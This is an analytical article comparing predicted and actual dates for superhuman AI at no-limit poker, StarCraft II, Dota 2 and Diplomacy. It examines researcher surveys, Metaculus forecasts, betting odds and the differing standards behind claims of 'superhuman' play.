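# Predicted and actual dates for superhuman AI in poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

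## The four games and the meanings of "superhuman"

Researchers have used games to measure progress in artificial intelligence for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In both games, players can see the whole position. AI mostly took longer to succeed at imperfect-information games, in which players cannot see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards or troops. Between 2017 and 2022, AI systems beat professionals or strong human players at four of these games: no-limit Texas hold'em poker, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the board game Diplomacy.

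AI researchers, online forecasters, bettors and individual experts had predicted dates for some of these events. Whether those dates were too pessimistic about AI depends a good deal on what counts as the event, because people have used "superhuman" for several quite different achievements.

### The rules, and why the games looked hard for machines

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player starts a hand with two private cards. The dealer then puts five shared cards face up on the table: three before the second round of betting, one before the third and one before the fourth. In every round a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the largest bet so far) or raise by any amount up to all the money they have left. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot. Otherwise, the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand made from their own two cards and the five on the table.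 *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes these rules for six players; the two-player form is called "heads-up". Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University, built both poker systems relevant here, Libratus and Pluribus.

Hidden cards, rather than size, set poker apart from Go. Heads-up no-limit poker has about 10^161 decision points, according to *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), and Go has roughly 10^170 positions, according to an estimate cited in *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019). A poker player who bets only with strong hands soon finds that everyone folds, so a good player has to bluff, but not too often. The value of a bet thus depends on how often the player makes it, which breaks the look-ahead search that worked for chess. Brown and Sandholm (2019) show why with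 rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player chooses in secret and expects the second to mix the three options evenly. A program that looks only one move ahead gives rock, paper and scissors the same value, zero, so it might as well play rock every time. The opponent then switches to paper and wins every time.

StarCraft II is played in real time, without turns. Two players mine resources, put up buildings and raise armies, and a player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Players can see only the areas near their own units, so they must send scouts into the "fog of war" that covers the rest of the map. They must also move a camera to look at different parts of the visible area. When DeepMind released its StarCraft research software, the paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) listed the obstacles for AI: hundreds of units to direct, about 10^8 possible actions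 at a given moment, and early building decisions whose consequences may not show until the armies meet thousands of steps later. At that time, even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs. Humans typically perform between 30 and 300 actions per minute (APM), and professionals often spike above 500. A program need not have any such limit, so it could win through speed instead of strategy.

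Dota 2 adds teammates, with two teams of five defending bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities and collects gold to make that hero stronger. Again, a team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. At each decision it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

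Teamwork adds less difficulty for a machine than one might expect. OpenAI Five ran a copy of the same network for each hero, and all five copies received nearly the same information. Brown and Sandholm point out that Dota 2 counts as a two-player game in game theory because teammates share one objective and can communicate freely.

Diplomacy puts seven players on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain "supply centres", and a player who controls 18 of those wins (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). There are no dice. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Every unit has the same strength, so a player needs a second unit in support to overcome a defender, and that unit often belongs to another player. In an example from *Learning to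 Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Germany can keep France out of Burgundy only with Italy's help.

In the full game, called press Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before giving orders. They make promises in these messages and may also try to deceive each other, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes. No-press Diplomacy has no messages, but it still differs from poker and Go because players have to cooperate with their rivals. Gray, Lerer and colleagues observed in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) that earlier breakthroughs had come in games of pure opposition or pure cooperation. In press Diplomacy, a program also has to hold a conversation, in which players can talk about anything, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Earlier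 programs had negotiated in a simplified formal code. Cicero, Meta's system for the full game, used a large language model to write ordinary English.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns points for moving a mug towards the sink and loses them for breaking it. Over many attempts, the program comes to favour actions that earn more points in the long run. In a game, the score can be just plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, though OpenAI's team also gave smaller rewards during play for things like collecting resources.

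In self-play, a program plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has opponents of about its own strength. Pluribus started by playing poker at random and used no human games. After each simulated hand, its algorithm reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and raised the probability of the alternatives that would have improved the result most. According to Brown and Sandholm, this step distinguishes their method from the self-play used for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its newest version and 20% against older ones.

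The method can also get stuck in a cycle. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that learns only to beat its latest opponent may keep switching among the three forever. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind addressed this problem in its StarCraft system, AlphaStar. The system first learned to imitate human games, then played in a league of many agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

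In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy called a Nash equilibrium will not lose on average whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger guarantee than match results can provide. The poker algorithm provably approaches such a strategy, and Libratus played an approximation to one. Pluribus, which played at a table of six, had no such guarantee, and neither did OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. The case for their superiority rests on the games they played, so it depends on who their opponents were and how many chances those opponents had.

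### Four standards that announcements blur

"Superhuman" is best reserved for a system that is reliably better than the best human players under stated rules. Many systems that have been called superhuman do not meet this standard.

The least demanding standard is **beating one professional**. An OpenAI program did this at Dota 2 in 2017, defeating a leading player known as Dendi in a cut-down version with one hero on each side. Canaan and colleagues recount that AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private and then lost a live game to MaNa. A win like these shows professional level, meaning that the system can beat some professionals. But it is a small sample, and a first meeting favours a player whose habits nobody has had time to study.

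**Beating most ranked players** compares a program with a whole population of players. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server. Gray and colleagues reported that their no-press Diplomacy program ranked in the top 2% on a popular website, and Cicero came in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in its online league. These figures come from many games against varied opponents, so they are better evidence of everyday strength than an exhibition. But a percentile depends on who else is ranked, and most of these players are not professionals. In a pool of 100,000 ranked players, a program above 99.8% of them could still have 200 players above it, and these would include the best in the world.

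Showing that a system can **beat the best players** requires the right opponents and enough games. Brown and Sandholm's stated aim for Pluribus was to consistently defeat human opponents, including elite professionals. Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in heads-up poker. OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against Team OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, but Berner and colleagues warn that a single showmatch "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players can come up with. In July 2019, Brown and Sandholm wrote that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems after playing them more, perhaps because those systems lacked the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium. They were recommending a rival approach, and DeepMind had not yet published its later AlphaStar results. Those results don't settle whether people could learn to beat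 AlphaStar, because it played under anonymous accounts, and its developers say this did not directly measure how it would hold up under repeated play.

Another meaning of "superhuman" is **winning through the same screen and controls, under the full rules**. Canaan and colleagues distinguish "input fairness", where both sides get the same information in the same form, from "output fairness", where both can act in the same ways and at the same speed. These matter a lot in video games but hardly at all in card and board games. Nobody would think AlphaGo a better Go player if a robot arm had placed its stones. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the game all at once at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find the same facts. It could also handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so its match against OG was not quite the game in which OG had won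 its title. The corresponding restriction in Diplomacy is the ban on messages.

Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that no contest between human and machine can be completely fair unless the machine is, in effect, a flesh-and-blood person. They may well be right, and this is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from a win at StarCraft. But we can judge a forecast without a completely fair contest, as long as its terms were fixed beforehand.

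A system can meet a hard standard for "superhuman" and miss one that looks easier. OpenAI Five beat world champions, but with only a fraction of the game's heroes available. The October 2019 version of AlphaStar played the full game, with a camera and a cap on its speed, but against opponents chosen by the server's matchmaking. Later writers have tended to overstate these results. Dharna and colleagues list AlphaStar among examples of "superhuman performance", although its developers claimed only Grandmaster level, the top league on the server. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) does the same for the Diplomacy program by Gray and colleagues, who called it "human-level" in their title.

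### Chronology and the question

Some dates below are match dates and others are publication dates. The entries for Pluribus and Cicero, and the October 2019 entry for AlphaStar, give the month the results were published; the games took place earlier.

| System | Game | Date | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em | January 2017 | Four specialist professionals |
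| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | December 2018 | Two professionals, TLO and MaNa |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | April 2019 | Team OG, world champions |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | July 2019 | Fifteen professionals |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | October 2019 | Ranked players on the official server |
| Cicero | Press Diplomacy | November 2022 | Players in an online league |

A forecast is too late, or too pessimistic about AI, if the event came before the predicted date, and too early if the event came afterwards or has not happened. Suppose a forecaster said in 2017 that AI would conquer StarCraft at the end of 2019. If "conquer" means beating a professional, the forecast was a year too late. If it means reliably beating the best players in the world, neither AlphaStar entry in the table is enough to show that this had happened by then, and the same forecast might be too early.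 Each prediction therefore has to be compared with the first result, if there is one, that matches the achievement it described.

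## What surveyed AI researchers predicted

In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning scientists when AI would be able to do a range of specific tasks, including playing poker and StarCraft II. They published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in 2017. Libratus had beaten four poker professionals by then, but everyone had answered the survey before that match, so the answers are forecasts.

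Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. People with strong opinions about the future of AI might be more likely to answer such a survey, so the group left the topic out of the invitation and offered to pay people for finishing. It later looked up a random sample of those who had not replied. These non-respondents had spent longer in the field than the respondents (11.1 years on average against 8.6) and had more citations (about 4,500 against 2,700). The group calls these differences small, which seems to understate them. But neither seniority nor citations predicted people's answers to the main question, on when machines would outperform humans at every task, so the tilt towards junior researchers may not matter much.

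The great advantage of a survey like this is that it records what a typical researcher believed before the event. People tend to remember individual predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong, whereas here everyone answered within the same two months and nobody could withdraw an answer later. But the group chose people by conference, and most machine-learning researchers have never worked on poker or StarCraft. Nor did they have long to think. The invitation page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, estimates 12 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered the automation of jobs, the causes of progress in AI and the risk of human extinction. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive.)

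Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, or "milestones", chosen at random. If all 352 people had answered all four, each task would have received 44 forecasts on average. Poker received 37, and StarCraft received 24, the fewest of any task.

### The wording of the questions

The poker task was to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The StarCraft task was to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". Dota 2 and Diplomacy were not on the list, so there are no survey predictions to compare with OpenAI Five or Cicero. The other game tasks included Atari games, Angry Birds, and Go with no more practice games than a human champion has played.

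The StarCraft wording combines two of the harder standards for "superhuman". The program must face the best players, and it must work from the picture a human sees, not a list of units and positions supplied by the game's software. But it only has to match the best players by winning half the games, and it can give commands far faster than any human could. The wording also leaves open how many games the program must play.

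The World Series of Poker is an annual series of tournaments, and luck strongly affects who wins each one. Many players who are not the best in the world are good enough to win, so the poker task, taken literally, requires less than superhuman play. However, tournament tables usually seat more than two players, so a two-player program such as Libratus would not obviously qualify.

Respondents also had to forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives more detailed results than the paper, includes the instruction to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so.

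This definition makes the forecasts hard to check. If nobody builds a StarCraft program that works from video, it might be because nobody can or because nobody wants to. If a lab does finish a system, the task was probably feasible some months earlier. For example, if a lab completed a poker program in July 2019 after a year's work, the task was arguably feasible by the survey's definition in July 2018, so a forecast of July 2019 would be a year too late.

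### Dates and probabilities

The group asked roughly half the respondents in how many years the task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asked the other half how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The table gives the median answers as AI Impacts reports them, followed by the aggregate that Grace and colleagues calculated from both halves.

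| | Poker | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50% chance | 3 years | 5 years |
| 90% chance | 5.5 years | 10 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 70% |
| Chance within 20 years | 90% | 90% |
| Chance within 50 years | 99% | 99% |
| Aggregate time to a 50% chance | 3.6 years | 6 years |
| Respondents | 37 | 24 |

Hardly any researchers thought AI was far from mastering poker or StarCraft. In the fixed-probabilities framing, poker had the earliest 50% date of all 32 tasks, and StarCraft tied with three others for fourth. By comparison, respondents gave 10 years for assembling any LEGO set and 50 for routinely proving publishable theorems. If the forecasts for games were too pessimistic, they were off by a few years.

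The two halves of the table don't agree very well, though. For poker, respondents who had to name dates put a 90% chance at five and a half years, around the end of 2021, while those who had to name probabilities gave only 70% for the next ten years, to mid-2026. Both groups came from the same conferences and were forecasting the same event.

People expect things later when they have to give a probability for a fixed year than when they have to give a year for a fixed probability. AI Impacts found this framing effect in most of the tasks and occupations in the survey, and in earlier trials with online workers. When asked about machines outperforming humans at every task, the median respondent in the fixed-probability group expected a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent in the fixed-year group expected a 30% chance. Grace and colleagues say that earlier forecasting research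 doesn't clearly show which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

How an event is described can matter even more. The same respondents' aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans within 45 years. When the survey asked other respondents about the automation of every occupation, the figure was 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. A question about beating people at a video game is more concrete than either, but an answer of "five years" may not reflect a precise belief that the respondent already held.

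### How much 12 or 20 answers can tell us

Respondents also disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) published the spread of answers in the 2016 data. Twenty people gave dates for poker. At least one thought that a lab could already do it in 2016, and at least one thought the chance would not reach 50% for 15 years. The middle half of the answers ran from two years to five. The StarCraft question had only 12 answers, which ran from two years to 60, with the middle half between 4 and 8.5 years.

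If we treat the 20 poker respondents as a random sample of the field, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the fifteenth-lowest, or roughly two to five years. The field's median prediction could therefore have been anywhere from mid-2018 to mid-2021. The interval for StarCraft is wider, and covers at least mid-2020 to the end of 2024.

The StarCraft figures differ, which may come from the same problem. AI Impacts gives a median of 70% for the chance within ten years, but Zhang and colleagues give 55%, from 12 people. (For poker, both give 70%.) The median of 12 answers is halfway between the sixth and the seventh, and these answers ranged from 5% to 100%, so including or leaving out one or two people could easily shift it by 15 points. I would not take either number to mean more than "more likely than not".

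Small groups of respondents could also differ by chance in their makeup. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A gap that large could skew the forecast of a group of 12. The gap seems to be much smaller for nearer events, since the two groups predicted 10.2 and 10.6 years for the automation of truck driving. Grace and colleagues do not break down the game forecasts by region.

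### Three dates for poker

There are several ways to turn the survey answers into a single date. For poker, three reasonable methods give mid-2019, the start of 2020 and mid-2021.

For example, suppose three forecasters, Ann, Ben and Cat, each estimate the number of years within which the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Shape | Scale |
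|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 years | 2.1 years | 6.9 years | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 19.4 years | 2 | 5 |
| Cat | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 4.4 years | 10 | 0.31 |

The simplest method is to take the **plain median** of the three 50% dates (2.1, 3.0 and 8.4 years), which is Cat's 3.0 years. The median is the same whether Ben says 8 years or 80. In the real survey, the 20 poker dates have a median of three years, which gives mid-2019 when counted from the end of May 2016. This method uses only the people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, which tends to produce earlier dates. It leaves out the 17 people in the other group because they never named a 50% date.

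Grace and colleagues used **averaged distributions** to include every respondent. They first turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve showing the probability that the event has happened by any given date. They used a gamma curve, which rises from zero towards 100% and has two adjustable numbers. The "shape" controls how tightly the probability bunches around one period, and the "scale" stretches the curve out in time. A computer picks the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three answers. The last two columns of the table give these numbers for Ann, Ben and Cat.

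The next step is to average the probabilities for each date. After three years, Ann's probability is 63%, Ben's is 12% and Cat's is 50%, an average of 42%. After three and a half years, they are 69%, 16% and 69%, an average of 51%. The average reaches 50% at about 3.4 years, a little later than the plain median, because Ben's low probabilities lower it. In the real survey, this method gave 3.6 years for poker, or about the start of 2020.

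Some of that delay comes from the framing, since this method includes the 17 people in the fixed-years group, who gave probabilities for set years. The earliest of those years was ten years away, so the curve has to estimate everything before then, which is when most people expected the event. If one respondent had given the median answers of 70%, 90% and 99%, a gamma curve through those points would reach 50% a little before six years, about twice as late as the median date from the other group. Nobody in the fixed-years group gave that six-year date, which comes from the curve.

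Zhang and colleagues used a different method, **median parameters**, when they reanalysed the 2016 data. They fitted the same gamma curves, then drew a new curve using the median of everyone's shapes and the median of everyone's scales. In the example, the shapes are 1, 2 and 10, so the median is Ben's 2. The scales are 0.31, 3 and 5, so the median is Ann's 3. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 3 reaches 50% at 5.0 years.

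That is two years later than the plain median for the same three forecasters. The result is slightly strange, because two of the three think the event has at least an even chance of happening within three years, and the combined curve matches none of their individual curves. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because research they cite found it more accurate than averaging, and because very extreme answers affect it less. For poker it gave 2021.4, or about the middle of 2021.

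The choice of method also changes how confident the group appears. With averaged distributions, poker had a 25% chance of being feasible by late 2017 and a 75% chance by the start of 2025. With median parameters, those dates are mid-2019 and late 2023. When Pluribus appeared in July 2019, the first method gave poker a 25% to 50% chance of being feasible by then, and the second gave it about 25%. Zhang and colleagues count Pluribus as meeting the milestone. On that view, the researchers' predicted date was almost exactly right, half a year too late or two years too late, depending on the method.

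StarCraft follows the same pattern. The plain median gives mid-2021, averaged distributions give mid-2022 and median parameters give spring 2023. But for a telephone banking task, median parameters gave an earlier date (2022.4) than averaged distributions (2024.7).

I don't think any of the three dates is the right one. The plain median is closest to what a typical respondent in the fixed-probabilities group said, while averaging gives some weight to everyone, including people who thought the event was far off. Median parameters might well make better forecasts, but here we want to know what researchers believed, and this method may produce a date that hardly any of them would have given. Both curve-fitting methods also use a gamma curve, which always approaches 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that the event will never happen.

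### The StarCraft question after 2016

Zhang and colleagues ran a new survey in September and October 2019, and in March 2020 they sent a corrected version to people whose questionnaire had been missing some questions. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, received 524 responses, and used 296 of them in the forecasting analysis. They also recontacted the 352 people who had responded in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

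Zhang and colleagues left StarCraft off their 2019 list, so their results contain no update to the 2016 forecast after AlphaStar's first wins over professionals, even from people who answered both times. They left out poker because they considered it done, but as of 2022 they did not regard StarCraft as done, since AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players.

The 2019 survey also asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", rather than when it would be feasible. This is much easier to check, but it is a harder standard because somebody has to do the work and announce it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the 2019 date is earlier than the 2016 date, researchers must therefore have become more optimistic, whereas a later date may only allow for the time between a task becoming feasible and somebody doing it.

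Angry Birds shows why dates from the two surveys are hard to compare. Under the median-parameters method, its 50% date moved from 2020.6 in the first survey to 2022.8 in the second. Researchers may have lost some confidence, or they may have thought that a lab could do it soon but that no large lab would bother. The fixed-years framing also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. The shorter periods suited tasks that people expected within the decade, but they are another reason the two dates don't measure quite the same thing.

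Atari games are the nearest thing to a substitute for StarCraft. The task was to outperform professional game testers on every Atari game, and its 50% date fell from 2033.7 to 2024.3. This looks like a dramatic change of mind. With averaged distributions, however, the date moved only from 2025.3 to 2023.0. Researchers did become more optimistic on either calculation, but whether they moved by nine years or by two depends mostly on how one combines the 2016 answers. (DeepMind published a system that met the Atari milestone in March 2020, so even the later forecasts were a few years too late.)

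The 2016 respondents were too pessimistic about Atari and poker, but not about everything. Their forecasts implied that about four of the milestones Zhang and colleagues followed would be met by January 2022, but Zhang and colleagues counted two.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. By then, anyone who answered a question about StarCraft could have known about AlphaStar, and their answer would depend on whether they thought it had already met the description. Such answers are still evidence of how researchers interpret the milestone. But the only evidence from these surveys of what researchers expected before AlphaStar comes from the 24 people who happened to get the StarCraft question in 2016, and only 12 of them gave a date.

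## What online forecasters, bettors and individual experts predicted

Only 12 researchers in the 2016 survey gave a date for StarCraft II, and the survey had no questions about Dota 2 or Diplomacy. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, attracted more forecasters for some of these games. Betting sites offered odds on Libratus, and journalists asked players and researchers what they expected. These people either volunteered a forecast or were chosen by reporters, so their forecasts don't show what a typical researcher believed. But many forecast a particular match or a definite result, which is easier to check than a claim about what a lab could do within a year.

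### StarCraft II on Metaculus

When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each user spreads their probability over a range of dates, and the site combines the answers. The crowd's median is the date by which it gives the event a 50% chance of happening, and the "middle half" of its forecast runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. Other questions ask how likely something is. Users can revise their answers until the question closes, and the table gives the last forecast for each question, or a recent one for Diplomacy.

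| Event | Forecasters | Crowd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores an "impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional | 258 | 8 August 2019 | 24 January 2019 |
| AI defeats a top-10 StarCraft II player | 154 | After 30 November 2023 | Not by 30 November 2023 |
| OpenAI Five wins its first match at The International 2018 | 39 | 69% | Lost |
| OpenAI Five wins most of its matches there | 48 | 89% | Lost both |
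| AI is superhuman at Diplomacy | 100 | 6 May 2027 | Not settled |

Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* covered the earliest of these events. It required little more than a win over one professional, the least demanding standard for "superhuman", though someone has to judge what counts as impressive. Metaculus settled the question as of 24 January 2019, when DeepMind (2019) announced AlphaStar's victory over MaNa. The crowd's median forecast was about six and a half months too late. The middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020, so the event came five days before that range began.

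This is only weak evidence that the crowd was too pessimistic. Even if forecasters judge their own uncertainty perfectly, a quarter of events will happen before the middle half of their forecast begins. DeepMind played the match on 19 December but did not announce the result for five weeks. The forecasters were in effect predicting the announcement, and their median date was nearly eight months after the match.

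An error of six months is also hard to interpret without knowing when people made the forecast. August 2019 was a very good guess at the beginning of 2017 but a poor one in mid-January 2019, shortly before the event. The crowd's last forecast combines new answers with old ones that users had not updated. It put a 25% chance on dates before 29 January, which suggests either that some users expected news within days or that others had left probability on dates that had already passed. Either way, we learn little about what they had expected two years earlier.

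Later forecasts tend to be more accurate because more of the relevant news is available. *A framework of prediction technologies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares Metaculus' accuracy at different times using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The crowd's median scored 0.123 when questions closed, but 0.153 when averaged over the whole time they were open. On questions from July 2018 onwards, the gap was larger, at 0.105 against 0.147. The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy (2023) also used closing-time forecasts when it analysed 69 settled Metaculus questions on AI progress. Closing-time scores overstate how well the crowd predicts events several years ahead.

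*When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), a Metaculus question, set a much harder test than a win over MaNa. It opened on 17 November 2019, the month after DeepMind published AlphaStar's Grandmaster result, and closed on 30 November 2023. The crowd's final forecast correctly put the event after the closing date, but by the last week it was clear that no such match had taken place. We can't tell from the final forecast whether the same people expected one within months when the question opened, and a median of "after November 2023" doesn't specify a date.

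The outcome also does not prove that AI could not have beaten a top-10 player by then, because labs may not have tried to build such a program or arrange the match.

### Diplomacy on Metaculus

The Metaculus question *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (2022) opened on 13 July 2022, four months before Meta announced Cicero, and can stay open until 2040. Cicero did not settle the question, because it finished in the top 10% of an online league's regular participants, which is well short of being reliably better than the best players. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later found that Cicero's strategy was stronger than human players' but that its communication was weaker than its strategy, and the best players master both.

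Forecasters on Metaculus have since moved their predicted date later. When 95 people had answered the question, the median was 20 November 2025. By August 2025, with 98 forecasters, it was 26 November 2026. With 100 forecasters, it was 6 May 2027, with an interquartile range from March 2026 to May 2029. Five new forecasters could hardly have moved the median by almost 18 months, so most of the change must come from people revising their dates or from the extra weight the site gives to recent answers. Between the first two readings, the forecasters' probability that the event would come after January 2040 also rose, from 0.9% to 5%.

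At least one of these dates was too early, since the question was still open after 20 November 2025. All three forecasts date from after Cicero, and they show that people who knew about it kept expecting superhuman play within a year or two and kept having to move the date back. They cannot show whether Cicero itself surprised the forecasters. Moving the date back isn't necessarily a mistake, because each year without a superhuman program is some evidence that one is further off. But the Metaculus forecast for Diplomacy could be given as 2025, 2026 or 2027, depending on when one looks.

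### OpenAI Five at The International 2018

In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams. The company aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the game's yearly world championship, but added "We may not succeed". On 5 August, the program played a public exhibition that OpenAI called the Benchmark. OpenAI reported that the program beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes, less than a third of the usual time. It also won its match against five much stronger players, most of them former professionals turned commentators. According to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018), their skill ratings still put them in the top 0.05% of players.

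The Metaculus crowd then became very confident. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches at The International?* was 89%, and a quarter of the answers were at 95% or above. The median was 69% on a narrower Metaculus question about whether OpenAI Five would win its first match there. OpenAI Five lost its first two games, which ended the best-of-three series. For a single forecast, the Brier score is the square of the probability given to the wrong outcome, so the crowd scored 0.79 on the first question and 0.48 on the second. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 on each.

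The two forecasts don't fit together well. If OpenAI Five had a 69% chance of winning each game, and the games were independent, its chance of winning at least two out of three was about 77%. To reach 89%, it would have needed nearly an 80% chance in each game. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the groups were small and perhaps answered on different days, but it suggests that nobody worked out either number very carefully.

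The Metaculus forecasters seem to have relied too heavily on the Benchmark. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) lists three changes in the 17 days between the two events, all of which made the task harder: the opponents were significantly better, a third party chose the heroes (in the Benchmark, the program had picked its own), and OpenAI had lifted the last major restriction separating the match from what most professionals consider real Dota. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) mentions that others had also predicted a win after the Benchmark.

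The crowd was too optimistic about AI here, though perhaps not by much. Eight months later, OpenAI Five beat Team OG in a match that OpenAI had announced would have similar rules to those of August 2018. If we treat that match as the first success, the crowd expected the win about eight months too early. Its error on AlphaStar was about as large, but in the opposite direction. Two events are too few to show much of a pattern, but they don't look like consistent pessimism about AI.

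### The odds against Libratus

Betting sites are the only source here where people lost money on wrong forecasts. On 11 January 2017, the first day of the Libratus match, Sandholm said that international betting sites had the program as a definite underdog, at odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against (Spice 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, Carnegie Mellon University). At 4 to 1, a $1 bet on Libratus gains $4 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't, so bettors break even in the long run if it has a 20% chance of winning. At 5 to 1, the break-even chance is about 17%. Bookmakers pay slightly less than fair odds to keep a margin, so they may have thought the true chance was even lower.

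Libratus won decisively. Bettors who gave it a one-in-five chance favored the wrong side, but one match can't show that their odds were unreasonable. They had some grounds for doubting Libratus. Carnegie Mellon's previous program, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015, and Libratus had not yet faced top professionals in public. Sandholm and Brown's programs had won the previous two Annual Computer Poker Competitions, but only against other programs. Poker fans may also have backed the players they admired.

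The surveyed researchers had been no more confident about 2017. By the averaging method, their answers implied a 25% chance that AI could succeed at poker by late that year, though they were forecasting success at the World Series of Poker, not in a two-player match.

We also know the odds mainly through Sandholm, the program's lead developer, and a win would look better if his program had been the underdog. Spice attributes the odds to him, and TechCentral.ie's *AI system beating human poker players at 20-day tournament* quotes him on the same figures about a week into the match. Darrow (2017), in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*, also reported that odds makers favoured the humans, so there is no particular reason to doubt it. But without the names of the sites or the amounts staked, we can't tell whether this was a busy market or a few novelty bets.

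Reports published during the match, such as IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker*, mention only these early odds, so they don't show how quickly bettors changed their minds. The scores gave bettors plenty of reason to do so. Libratus led by about $74,000 in chips after the first day and by more than twice that after the second. The professionals came back to within $50,000 on day six but were $677,000 behind by day ten. The South China Morning Post's *World's best poker bot learning now crushing humanity again* called that lead "likely insurmountable".

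### Poker players and researchers

The players were much less confident before the second Carnegie Mellon match than before the first. In 2015, the professionals were confident that they would crush Claudico, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and they did win. During that match, Sandholm said only that he was "still hopeful" that Claudico could challenge them. Before the 2017 rematch, Jason Les, who played in both matches, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante* that the outcome was hard to predict because the program was presumably better, but so were the players. Craig Clark, the general manager of the casino that hosted the match, thought that the odds might favour the computer.

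Les gave Spice a good reason for his caution when he compared Libratus to someone who had practised poker in Antarctica for years and was only now starting to play other people. Professionals know how strong other professionals are, but forecasting the match also required knowing how strong Libratus was, and only its developers had much information about that. A player's confidence is therefore poor evidence about the state of research, even when the player turns out to be right.

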